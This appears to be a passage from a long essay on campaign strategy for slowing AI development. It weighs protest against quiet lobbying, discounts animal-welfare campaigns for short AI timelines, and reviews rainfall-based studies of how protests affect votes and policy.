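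Others think China's position is more open than it looks. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering", but Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that official critics mostly objected to how he wrote about China and to his call for tighter chip controls. They found scepticism about a slowdown in the wider Chinese policy community, though some influential members privately expressed interest in one. Singer thinks Beijing might reconsider if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the contest to a race that both runners can agree to cancel. If the two countries are about level, each has a serious chance of losing, so both have a reason to call it off, but this reasoning will not persuade a government that believes it is well ahead.

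The competition argument weakens the case for demanding a complete stop, but it has much less bearing on how to campaign. Halting American AI would create the same problem whether a lobbyist quietly persuaded Congress to do it or a crowd forced it to. Leicht prefers quiet diplomacy because a treaty needs compromises that a public campaign could make harder. That seems right for the negotiation itself, but someone first has to give the American president a reason to negotiate.

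### Protesting before people know the subject

Some people want public support but think small protests are the wrong way to start. One is Thane, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), he argued that further attempts to convince researchers and officials had almost no value, and he proposed reaching ordinary people through newspapers, podcasts and comedians. He considered PauseAI's protests premature.

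Thane starts from the idea that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time. Someone who first hears about the risk of human extinction from AI from a few odd-looking protesters may dismiss it, and will be harder to convince later. Leicht makes a similar point about experts' reputations, but Thane is concerned with the movement's future recruits.

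Thane also described how protests grow. Some people will turn up alone, while others wait until they have seen a certain number take part. Suppose 30 people in a city will protest alone, another 40 will join once they have seen 30, and 200 more once they have seen 70. Attendance goes from 30 to 70 to 270. If the 40 want to see 50 people first, attendance stays at 30. On this account, organisers should inform the public first, so that more people are ready to join early. A PauseAI organiser said in the comments that the San Francisco protests had drawn a roughly constant 25 to 40 people, as a stalled movement would, though the group had added locations.

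The organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones and that Thane had no evidence of harm. Another commenter remembered that large German demonstrations against internet laws and against a new railway station in Stuttgart took place without a long run of small protests first. Others answered that the railway protesters could draw on decades of environmental campaigning in the region. These examples show that a movement can skip years of small protests if people already care about something similar, but not that small protests put anyone off.

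A PauseAI volunteer who handed out leaflets estimated that between a quarter and a half of the people who stopped to talk were open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and that most of the others didn't actively disagree. The most common serious objection the volunteer heard was that ordinary people can't change anything. Thane welcomed this as the kind of information he had wanted. The estimate probably overstates public sympathy, because it comes from a committed volunteer who talked only to people willing to stop, but it is still weak evidence against the fear that activists frighten people away.

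Thane's argument was also stronger in early 2025, when he could say that most people had no opinion about AI risk. By 2026, according to jasmi.news, AI was becoming politically important to voters faster than any other issue, so fewer people would now first hear about the subject at a protest. If timelines are short, a campaigner who waits for the public to become fully informed may never hold a protest.

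### What Leicht wrote in 2026

In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht still held that a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail." He argued that once AI becomes a major political issue, the fate of AI policy will depend more on inflation, unemployment and the popularity of particular politicians than on the quality of any proposal. He concluded that policies that need precision should be kept out of public attention for as long as possible. He admitted some discomfort about keeping the public at a distance, but thought elected representatives should have a chance to work on the problem before voters judged the results.

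He did become more specific about where public pressure helps. He wrote that it works very well for stopping legislation, because people who agree on nothing else can all oppose the same bill. He also thought large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs would be impossible without it. He suggested that advocates use the threat of a populist backlash to push companies towards compromise. This tactic still depends on public mobilisation, since companies will fear a backlash only if angry voters and people willing to organise them already exist.

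By August he could also see "a good version" of a slowdown, in which AI companies jointly moved some computing power away from training new models. He still opposed an indefinite pause, mainly because he thought no government would choose to crash the stock market. He said that even mass unemployment would lead politicians to restrict the use of AI at work rather than its development.

Leicht's own plan also has a timing problem. In March he proposed transparency rules first, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix the problems they found, and thought this could happen within "months to years". In September he wrote that an industry slowdown would need government help to keep companies from defecting, that President Trump was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Leicht gives good reasons to doubt that a mass movement would produce the right policy quickly,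 but he has not shown that quiet expert work would produce it sooner.

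## The view that the soonest payoff should win

Nobody has shown that either protest or lobbying is reliably faster, so some advocates instead compare individual tactics by how soon each would show results, and favor moving money to the quickest. Animal advocates have developed this idea in the most detail. They treat transformative AI as an outside event that could end the benefits of their work at any time.

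*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and West, 2025) gives the charity Anima International advice based on about three days' work. Lizka and West expect little about the world to be the same by 2035, and they doubt that McDonald's would keep a promise to buy cage-free eggs once AI had transformed the economy. They would count only what animals gain before that change, unless advocates have a specific reason to think a benefit would survive it. Their simplest rule is to ignore any benefit that takes more than ten years to arrive, though they call this very simplistic.

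Allowing for AI can change an estimate greatly. One analysis of Anima's work in Poland assumed that company pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. When Lizka and West made a rough allowance for AI, the median fell to 9 years.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance h of arriving every year, and that its arrival ends whatever a campaign has achieved. A campaign that takes L years to produce benefits then helps only if transformative AI has not arrived by that time, and the chance of that is e^(-hL), where e is about 2.718. Because the yearly chance never changes, the benefits of a campaign that does succeed in time will last as long on average as those of a campaign that worked immediately. The delayed campaign therefore keeps a share e^(-hL) of the value it would have had with no delay.

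The table compares a campaign that takes one year to show results with one that takes eight.

| Yearly chance of transformative AI (h) | Share kept after a 1-year lag | Share kept after an 8-year lag | Weight of the slower campaign relative to the faster one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

An advocate who thinks h is 5% should choose the eight-year campaign only if it would do at least 1.4 times as much good as the one-year campaign in a world without AI. At 25%, it would have to do almost six times as much.

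Forecasts vary enough to support any of these rates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, or roughly 4.5% a year. His median date was 2038 when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in August 2026, before the autumn's evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, corresponds to a rate of about 40% a year. At that rate, the eight-year campaign would have 6% of the weight of the one-year campaign.

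Assuming a constant yearly chance also slightly undervalues slow campaigns. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and whose median date for AI that matches top experts at almost every intellectual task is 2030. Kokotajlo also gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years, whereas a constant yearly chance with the same median would give about 1%. Someone this uncertain should discount slow work less steeply. For example, an advocate comparing one-off benefits who gives equal odds to yearly rates of 5% and 25% should give the eight-year campaign a relative weight of 0.47. Using the average rate of 15% would give only 0.35.

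*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* applies similar reasoning to a funder's whole budget. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In one example, quick projects do five times as much good as slow ones in their first year but a quarter as much in the long run. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 rather than by 2040, the funder spends more on quick projects. The funder still supports both kinds, because each becomes less cost-effective as the best opportunities run out.

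### How long animals wait

Farms cannot respond at once when people change what they eat or when companies make promises. Hazo (2025), in *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, examines these delays. American farmers usually slaughter beef cattle at 18 to 22 months, so they have already bred most of the cattle that people will eat over the next year and a half. If people eat less beef, the price falls first and farmers breed fewer cattle later. Chickens raised for meat live only four to six weeks, but breeders also have to shrink the flocks of parents, grandparents and great-grandparents that produce them. Hazo guesses that chicken production still adjusts faster than cattle production.

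Corporate campaigns vary more in how soon they help animals. An egg producer who gives up cages has to convert old buildings or put up new ones, which takes months or years. Switching to slower-growing breeds of chicken could take even longer, since breeders need several generations of new breeding stock before the first of these birds reaches a farm. But a stunning machine can spare animals pain from the day a slaughterhouse installs it.

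A commenter who works on company pledges disagreed with parts of this ranking. Breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing birds to meet earlier pledges, so expanding them takes only a year or two. A farmer whose hens are near the end of their lives can convert a barn about as quickly as a slaughterhouse can buy a stunner. The commenter added that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than the method of slaughter does. If so, advocates who always chose the quickest reform would sometimes choose one that helps chickens much less.

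Speed can also be a sign that a campaign made little difference. Egg producers build cage-free barns in advance when they expect demand to grow, so a pledge they saw coming takes effect sooner. Hazo points out that a surprise pledge probably changes more, but producers then have to start building from nothing. A funder who looks only at speed could pay for changes that were already under way.

Even the quickest campaigns lose value if AI timelines are short. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives stunners to shrimp producers, told an evaluator that a stunner is usually running six to eight months after a producer signs an agreement. In a comment on Lizka and West's post, Vasco Grilo added a year for reaching the agreement, so the first benefit comes about 1.6 years after the donation. Grilo had previously counted ten years of benefits. Of that value, 34% remains if the benefits stop five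 years after the donation, and 84% if they stop after ten.

Temporary gains look better when time is short. In the discussion under Hazo's post, West compared saving 4 animals a year indefinitely with saving 5 a year for ten years. If farming becomes irrelevant in ten years, the permanent option saves 40 animals and the temporary one saves 50. If farming lasts twenty years, the permanent option saves 80 and the temporary one still saves 50. The two options save the same number if farming lasts twelve and a half years.

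West considered campaigns that delay a farm's construction. If a farm takes five years to build and farming becomes irrelevant in ten, a five-year delay achieves as much as stopping the farm forever. Another commenter objected that the delay prevents the same five years of farming whether farming ends in ten years or twenty. West agreed, but said a short timeline makes the delay more attractive relative to tactics whose benefits come later. Local protests that can only delay a project for a few years are therefore relatively more worthwhile for people who expect AI to change everything soon.

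### Which tactics gain

In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) describes a focus on immediate results as one of several reasonable responses to short timelines. Advocates who chose it would drop speculative work on legislation in favour of corporate campaigns or, perhaps better, direct help for producers willing to change. Harris warns that this is not business as usual, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. At h = 25%, a four-year campaign keeps 37% of its value.

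Hazo also expects most new laws to come too late, partly because legislators give an industry time to adjust. The exceptions are court orders that stop ongoing cruelty and campaigns to block harmful policies, both of which can work immediately. Advocates therefore have another reason, besides Leicht's, to use public pressure to block bills.

Other advocates' conclusions favour influencing powerful people directly. Taylor had been working to end factory farming by 2100. In *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* (2025), he assumes even odds of AGI within five to ten years and proposes trying to align advanced AI, and the people who control it, with animals' interests by 2030. He would keep some work going in case AI takes longer, but would put less into educating the public and more into reaching influential people in places like the San Francisco Bay Area and Beijing.

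Lizka and West advise against building a mass movement around AI and animals, but they also doubt Taylor's approach. Developers may train future models by completely different methods, or undo a change that annoys customers, such as making a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. A campaign to change the values of today's AI models could therefore show results within months but have no effect on the future models that matter.

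Even if advocates agree about AI timelines and the discounting formula, some could therefore move money towards public pressure and others towards quiet work, because they have different tactics available.

### Benefits that might outlast AI

All this depends on the assumption that transformative AI would end a campaign's benefits. Lewis Bollard, who then led farm animal grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, questioned this assumption in a comment to Lizka and West. He described six possible worlds in 2050. In three, the McDonald's egg pledge no longer matters, for example because people have uploaded their minds to computers or eat only cultivated meat, grown from animal cells. In the other three, the pledge still matters because McDonald's survives radical change, AI matters about as much as the internet, or nobody has built AGI. Bollard did not think the first three were obviously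 more likely.

West replied that companies already use high egg prices as an excuse to drop their pledges, and that an upended world would give them a better excuse. He also thought that a company able to run restaurants without people would soon find something more profitable than caged hens. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, gave a 65% chance that everyone would be dead or uploaded, 15% that AI would transform food and 15% that there would be no AGI, leaving 5% for all other scenarios. A third commenter thought it more likely than not that AI's effects would either take more than ten years or be less than radical. These are personal guesses, but they differ enough to change which campaign an advocate should fund.

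A related dispute is whether factory farming would survive transformative AI. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and, if it does, a 40% chance that cultivated meat or another method without living animals supplies most of the world's meat. Together these make a 32% chance that factory farms become obsolete, assuming humans still exist. According to the paper, AI would also make ordinary meat cheaper, and people rich enough to ignore the price might prefer meat that seemed natural to them.

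In the comments, West wrote that most AI safety people he knows are resigned to biological humans disappearing, or to a few surviving and living much as the Amish do today. People who expect this find it hard to worry about the future of chicken farming. Another commenter suspected that both sides are biased, animal advocates because they want to believe their work will still matter, and people outside the field because they have less experience of how attached consumers are to conventional meat.

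Even if factory farms survive, slow campaigns are worthwhile only if advocates have some reason to think that their particular law or promise will carry over. Farms could continue under new owners who don't know about a pledge made in 2025, for example. Lizka and West could not find such a reason for the usual campaigns. If factory farming instead ends by default, only the animals helped before then would benefit, which strengthens the case for speed.

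Still, even a modest chance of survival changes the result considerably. If there is a 20% chance that AI would leave a campaign and its benefits intact, the relative weight of the eight-year campaign at h = 25% rises from 0.17 to 0.37. Lizka and West's advice to count later benefits as roughly zero is therefore a much stronger claim than it may seem, and it needs better evidence than anyone has produced.

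### Larger payoffs that take longer

Transformative AI is also not a decisive reason to choose quick projects over much better slow ones. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI. His example is a new book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the project keeps 80% of its value. At the 25% rate in the table, it would keep 29%, and far fewer books would be worth writing.

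Long plans were also fragile before anyone worried about AI. If a campaign has a 5% chance each year of failing because it loses its funding or its political allies, it has only a 46% chance of lasting fifteen years. An advocate who has taken this risk into account may already have chosen the quick project, so AI would give her no reason to change her plans. Some donors may also prefer quick projects because they hate to see their money achieve nothing. They might refuse a project with a 5% chance of success even if its potential benefits made it the best bet, and the discounting formula does not justify that.

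*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Harris's. It gives a better than 20% chance that transformative AI will produce a technical plan for cultivated meat within 15 years, and suggests that this could make campaigns against factory farming 2 to 10 times as cost-effective. It recommends investing money and building the movement now, and spending later. If the chance were exactly 20% and nothing else changed, waiting would multiply the expected value of a donation by 1.2 to 2.8.

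But a commenter on *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* argued that if the world or animal donors become far richer, better treatment for animals will cost almost nothing. The money advocates had saved would then mostly pay for improvements that others would have funded anyway. The plan also assumes that AI will transform meat production while leaving human campaigners with useful work to do. A small reserve seems sensible, but stopping most current campaigns would be risky.

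Advocates could also bet on longer timelines. Hazo suggests that the animal movement might do better to see itself as making such a bet, and Harris accepts this for groups unusually well placed to do long-term work. This division of labour is reasonable if those groups could do little in the next three years anyway, but it would be a poor reason for a group that could switch to something quicker to keep its existing plans simply because it prefers them.

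Someone who expects AI to arrive soon may wonder why she is working on chicken welfare. A commenter on the AGI spending model thought that funders who responded to imminent AGI by rushing money into quick welfare projects, when they could try to influence the change itself, would be almost a parody. Harris has moved much of his career to AI, and notes that people who have run corporate campaigns for animals could run similar ones against AI companies.

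### Campaigns about AI itself

For those campaigns, the arrival of transformative AI affects when most of the benefits come, as well as when they end. Hens benefit from an egg pledge in every year that it lasts, so each year of delay loses something. A rule on dangerous AI does most of its good when the dangerous systems arrive, and campaigners might also change that date. If the systems arrive in 2032, winning the rule in 2031 may achieve almost as much as winning it in 2028, while winning it in 2033 may achieve nothing.

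In a hypothetical case, a funder sees an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive in three years and a 20% chance that it will take ten. A public campaign would take four years and have a 20% chance of winning a strong law that reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Lobbying would take one year and have a 30% chance of winning a weaker rule that reduces the risk by 2 points.

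Lobbying is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. The campaign has enough time only if AI takes ten years, so it is worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 points, and the funder should choose lobbying. If the two dates were equally likely, the campaign would be worth 1 point and would be the better choice, even though it would be too late half the time.

Now suppose the weaker rule would also delay AI by two years. If the lobbyists win, the campaign will have time to finish even on the shorter timeline. Its chance of having enough time rises from 20% to 44%, and its value rises from 0.4 to 0.88 points. A quick protest could just as easily win a delay that gave diplomats time to finish a treaty. A funder who scored each tactic separately would miss this benefit. But a delay as short as Anthropic's recent training delay would not help a four-year campaign.

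In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor propose that advocates choose between timelines by considering how likely each one is and how much difference they could make if it turned out to be right. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on dates around 2027 if they want to prevent an AI takeover. For funders, dates around 2035 look better, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry.

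Growth is part of their reasoning. The effective altruism community, a network of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a movement would grow to between 2.4 and 7.5 times its present size in nine years. A protest group might not grow that fast, but one that did could try things in 2035 that would be hopeless today.

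In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney leans towards earlier dates and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. People who prepare for an early arrival can usually make new plans if AI takes longer, but those who prepare for a late one may have no time to adjust. He makes an exception for movement building, and perhaps for some international agreements, because they require many steps in order and can't be rushed at the end.

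Ord told Wiblin that governments should prepare for AI to arrive early while also building movements and treaties that may take many years. A funder who shares his forecast could reasonably support both a protest group that can act this year and one that might be large by 2035. A funder who shares Christiano's forecast has little reason to support the second group unless someone else can first give it several more years to grow.

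## What studies have measured about the effects of protest

Comparing fast and slow campaigns only makes sense if campaigns achieve something. It is hard to establish whether protests do, because people tend to protest where many of their neighbours already agree with them. The economist Daniel Hungerman explained the problem on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, using the example of Earth Day, the mass environmental event of April 1970. One would expect a bigger turnout in Boulder, Colorado, than in Gary, Indiana, but Boulder would probably have ended up greener than Gary even if nobody had come.

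Researchers can't assign protests to towns at random, so the best available evidence comes from natural experiments, which use chance variation to estimate cause and effect. Most of those on protest use the weather, because rain keeps some people at home. If two counties had the same chance of rain on the day of a protest and it rained in only one, later differences between them may be due to the smaller crowd in the rainy county.

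### The Tea Party rallies

*Do Political Protests Matter*, by Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), is the best-known study of this kind. It examines the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the movement's rallies on 15 April 2009, the day income tax returns were due. Of 2,758 counties, the researchers compared the 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with the rest. They adjusted for how often it normally rains in each county in April, and for factors such as income, race and earlier election results. Rain cut attendance roughly in half.

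"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" compared counties where it rained on the day of the April 2009 Tea Party rallies with counties where it didn't, because rain kept some protesters home. In the November 2010 midterms, Republican House candidates received fewer votes in the rainy counties. The drop equaled 1.04% of the population and lowered their share of the votes cast by 1.55 percentage points. Dividing the drop in Republican votes by the drop in rally attendance gives about 12 votes for each protester. The Democratic vote count barely changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more conservatives to vote.

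Rain might predict votes for reasons unrelated to the rallies. It falls on whole regions at once, and a rainy region could be drifting away from the Republicans by coincidence. Madestam and colleagues first checked that rain on the day of the rallies did not predict the 2008 results, which no rally in 2009 could have affected. They then repeated the analysis using rain on 627 placebo dates, which were other April days between 1980 and 2008 when rain should have had no effect on the 2010 election. For the Republican share of the vote, 3.7% of the placebo dates gave a larger drop than the real date did, and 9.1% gave a larger change in either direction. The evidence for the voting result alone is therefore only moderately strong. When the researchers averaged all their outcomes together, no placebo date gave as large a drop as the real date did.

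The rallies seem to have worked more by recruiting people than by sending legislators a message. Where it stayed dry for the 2009 rallies, the next year's rallies were about twice as big and the movement had 13% more local organisers. In October 2010, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, compared with an average of 12%. If the rallies had worked only because politicians learned from them what voters wanted, the effect should have faded as politicians got better information from other sources, but it did not. The researchers think that people met at the rallies and later organised together. A group with no local chapter for newcomers to join might therefore get much less out of a march.

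### The Women's March

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, tried the same method but found that rain did not predict how many people marched. They then used an algorithm to select the best predictor from 50 weather measures, and it was how far the temperature was from normal for the month.

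The researchers used temperature to estimate that an extra 1,000 protesters in a county gained women and ethnic minority candidates about 3,000 votes in the 2018 House election. Women in both parties benefited, although most of the gain went to white women and little to women from minorities. Letting an algorithm choose the weather measure is a recognised technique, but it is less convincing than using rain because the researchers turned to it after their first choice had failed. They did check that unusual temperatures on January days in earlier years did not predict attendance at the march.

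In *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation*, Moresi studied the same march by comparing places at different distances from a protest. More women ran in Republican primaries near the protests, but they did not win. Democratic women made large gains in 2018 whether or not there had been a protest nearby, which Moresi attributes to better coordination by the party. Moresi therefore finds that the marchers won no additional seats, while the other study credits them with thousands of votes per county. Both could be right if the extra votes went to candidates who would have won or lost anyway.

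### Earth Day

*Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) looked for effects over a much longer period. Between 20 and 25 million people, about one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. Some marched, but many attended talks or picked up litter, so it was only partly a protest.

In national surveys from 1977 to 1993, people in places that had been unusually wet on Earth Day in 1970 were less likely to want more spending on the environment. The difference was clear among people who had been under 20 in 1970, and each extra millimetre of rain reduced support by about as much as being a year older. Wetter places also had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades, and a larger share of babies born there from 1980 to 1988 had congenital abnormalities. Rain on other days in April 1970 generally had no such effects.

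The history of Albion, Michigan, shows how a single day could have such lasting effects. A student named Walt Pomeroy led a clean-up of part of the Kalamazoo River there, and the city then turned the site into a park that still exists. Albion also set up a recycling centre. Pomeroy later founded a statewide network of student environmental groups and then worked for the National Audubon Society, a conservation charity.

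The study's weak point is that nobody counted how many people came in each county. The best survey Hungerman and Moorthy could find included 1,300 young adults, only 48 of whom reported demonstrating in 1970. The researchers also tested several other pollutants and found no effect. They had expected this because those pollutants can drift for hundreds of miles, but it also means the carbon monoxide result could have been luck. The finding on birth defects is statistically the strongest but also the hardest to believe, since it would mean that a day of talks and litter-picking changed local health more than ten years later. The change in young people's attitudes is more plausible.

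### Black Lives Matter and the civil rights movement

A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests shows why placebo tests matter. Klein Teeselink and Melios used rain to estimate that an extra 1% of a county's population protesting raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.3 points. But rain was also a statistically significant predictor of the election result in six of the nine placebo periods they tested. The estimated effect of rain in the two weeks from 29 April, before the police killing of George Floyd set off the protests, was almost as large as that of rain during the protests. The researchers suggested that the earlier rain was a proxy for the later rain, because a wet June often follows a wet April. This may be true, but the result could equally be due to something else about rainy places, so the study can't show that the protests won votes.

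In a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6% to 2.5% in nearby counties, according to a summary by PoliSciData. The summary also reports that violence by protesters shifted between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, possibly enough to decide the election. For the estimate on violence, Wasow used rainfall as a source of random variation in where protests occurred. For nonviolent protest, he matched counties with similar populations. This evidence is weaker because it leaves open the possibility that people protested where opinion was already moving their way.

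Other researchers have reached different conclusions about disruption and violence. Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues argue in *When Are Social Protests Effective* that much of this disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. They conclude from the literature that peaceful and lawful protest is best at getting sympathetic people to join in, while strikes, blockades and sometimes riots can get resistant people to accept a change in policy. In an article by Blei, political scientist Ryan Enos cautioned against applying Wasow's findings to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

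### What one more protester adds

Michael Dickens reviewed these natural experiments in 2025. He had donated to PauseAI US the year before and admitted that he would prefer to find that protests work. He concluded that there was a 90% chance that they do in certain contexts, and combined the results into one estimate of 11.95, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 20.

The number means that if an extra 1% of a county's residents protest, the side they favour gains about 12 percentage points of the vote. Protests are usually much smaller. In a county of 100,000 people where 40,000 vote, 100 extra protesters would gain their side 1.2 points, or about 480 votes. If the estimate is correct, that is almost five votes per protester, which is a large effect for an afternoon's effort.

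But the estimate combines just two studies, the Tea Party study and Larreboure and González's study of the Women's March. The Women's March study, in which rain failed to predict attendance, has about three-quarters of the weight because it was more precise. Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter study because of its placebo results. Including it would have lowered the estimate to 7.89.

He also considered what would happen if researchers had done similar studies, found no effect and never published them. Adding one such imaginary study for each real one reduced the estimate to 6.43, which was no longer clearly different from zero. Adding Wasow's result on violent protest to a separate calculation of changes in vote share and support had a similar effect. The case that protest helps therefore depends on treating peaceful and violent protest separately, which is sensible but based on a small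 number of studies.

A 2022 literature review by James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab had reached similar conclusions. They had medium confidence that protest movements can shift votes by 2% to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%, but low confidence about policy effects and lasting effects. Dickens thought these ratings were reasonable, but said the review was too willing to treat correlations as causes.

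A harsher critic objected that the lab had based its confidence on how many studies supported a claim. With enough studies, some will support any claim by luck. Özden replied that he and Glover had looked for studies on both sides, and that all five good studies of voting had found a positive effect in at least some cases, which he said was extremely unlikely to happen by chance. He accepted that there was some publication bias, which weakens his reply because studies that found no effect may not have been published.

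The critic also pointed out that the lab had deliberately studied unusually influential movements. Özden agreed, and explained that he wanted to know what protest can achieve at its best and that academics have published almost nothing on small protests. A donor deciding whether to fund a new group needs to know what protests typically achieve, including those that nobody remembers. Özden thought that the most effective movements achieve at least ten times as much for their cost as a typical one.

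### Objections to the rainfall method

Besides reducing attendance, rain may make a rally less enjoyable for those who come or discourage reporters from covering it, as Madestam and colleagues acknowledge. Newspapers in rainy areas published 20% to 25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. If rain itself kept reporters away, some of the lost Republican votes were due to reduced coverage rather than low attendance, and the figure of 12 votes per protester is too high, though the rallies would still have made a difference.

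The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has a more fundamental objection. He reviewed studies that use weather in this way and found nearly 200 variables that researchers have linked to it, any of which, rather than the protest, might explain the outcome. Placebo dates partly address this problem, since most of these variables would also respond to rain on an ordinary April day. Placebo dates help less if something else important happened on the day of the protest.

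Even if the method works perfectly, it measures the effect of a bigger crowd at a nationwide event. Average attendance was 815 in counties that had a Tea Party rally, while AI safety protests up to mid-2026 drew at most 300 people. A hundred extra people at a national event with reporters in every state may win votes that a hundred people outside one company's office would not.

Tea Party protesters also had an obvious party to vote for, and the women's marchers could vote for women. Someone who leaves an AI protest wanting to vote for a slowdown may find that neither candidate has mentioned one. The extra activists might help an AI campaign more than the extra votes, since they could ask both candidates about a slowdown.

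### From votes to policy

Evidence that protest changes policy is weaker. Some of the best comes from the Tea Party study. The American Conservative Union, a pressure group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 based on their votes. In 2010, representatives whose districts had been dry on the day of the rallies scored 3 to 4 points higher than those whose districts had been wet, a difference of about one extra conservative vote out of 24. Democrats in dry districts were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election. But Madestam and colleagues note that many bills would have passed regardless, so one changed vote often made no difference to the law.

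Other researchers have mostly relied on correlations. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* collects many of their results. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in the answer. Jon Agnone estimated that each additional environmental protest covered by the New York Times between 1960 and 1998 raised the likelihood that Congress would pass environmental legislation by 1.2%. In Belgium, each extra demonstration in the 1990s was associated with 0.8% more discussion of the issue in ministers' meetings and 1% more laws about it, but ministers may have been responding to the same events that led people to protest.

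Protest seems to affect whether politicians discuss a subject more than what they do about it. Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule found that more environmental protest led to more congressional hearings between 1961 and 1990, but had little effect on which laws passed. Doug McAdam and Yang Su found that large demonstrations against the Vietnam War led Congress to vote on the war more often, but didn't make the votes more favourable to peace. Disruptive protests, which often included violence or damage to property, made votes more favourable to peace but less frequent.

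This is a serious problem for AI campaigners, because many people already want regulation and the dispute is about what the rules should contain. In one experiment, Belgian politicians read invented news reports about protests and moved towards the protesters' position, especially if the crowd was large and everyone in it wanted the same thing. A coalition of data centre opponents, worried parents and people afraid of extinction may be larger but less united.

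Climate Emergency Fund also cites Edwin Amenta and colleagues' review of research published in leading journals from 2000 to 2009. Of 54 movements, 50 had some influence on policy. Most of them were large and famous, such as the labour and civil rights movements, so the success rate for movements in general must be much lower. Amenta and colleagues found that movements had more difficulty when the issue was a military one and when a lot of money or political power was at stake, and both conditions apply to AI.

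### How soon the effects appeared

Some effects of protest came quickly. Wasow said in Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism* that a nonviolent protest in the news predicted a front-page headline mentioning civil rights the next day. In Britain, the share of people who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% to 29% around the time that the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied parts of London in April 2019. David Attenborough's BBC documentary on climate change also came out that month, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the protests.

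| Effect | Time after the protest |
|---|---|
| Civil rights headlines on front pages | 1 day |
| More newspaper articles about the Tea Party | Within a week |
| More conservative votes in Congress after the Tea Party rallies | Within 9 months |
| Larger Tea Party rallies | 1 year |
| More Republican votes | 19 months |
| More votes for women after the Women's March | 21 months |
| Less carbon monoxide after Earth Day | About 5 years |
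| More support for environmental spending after Earth Day | 7 to 23 years |

The longest delays partly reflect when researchers had data. The surveys that Hungerman and Moorthy used began in 1977, so attitudes could have changed years earlier. Their carbon monoxide readings began in 1970, but the effect on carbon monoxide became clear only in the mid-1970s.

Effects on voting also have to wait for an election, so someone who marches in December 2026 can't affect the general vote for the House until November 2028. If transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, a vote won after 19 months keeps about two-thirds of its value, and a change in attitudes that takes ten years keeps less than a tenth. People who expect the decisive period to be 2027 should therefore largely ignore effects on elections and on the next generation, and judge a protest by whether it gets coverage, brings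 in organisers or changes how sitting legislators vote. The Tea Party rallies did all of this within a year, but they drew hundreds of thousands of people.

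## How long past campaigns against technologies took

The natural experiments only estimate what a bigger crowd adds on one day, so evidence on whether a campaign lasting several years can hold back a technology has to come from history. The most encouraging case for AI campaigners is the European fight over genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered directly, for instance so that they survive a weedkiller. In early 1996 most European governments were content to let these crops in, but by the summer of 1999 the European Union had stopped approving them.

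### Europe turns against GM food

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of agricultural biotechnology. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, describes arguments over new laws in Denmark and Germany in the late 1980s, but the arguments had died down by the early 1990s. France hardly discussed the subject for almost twenty years and became a leader in the field.

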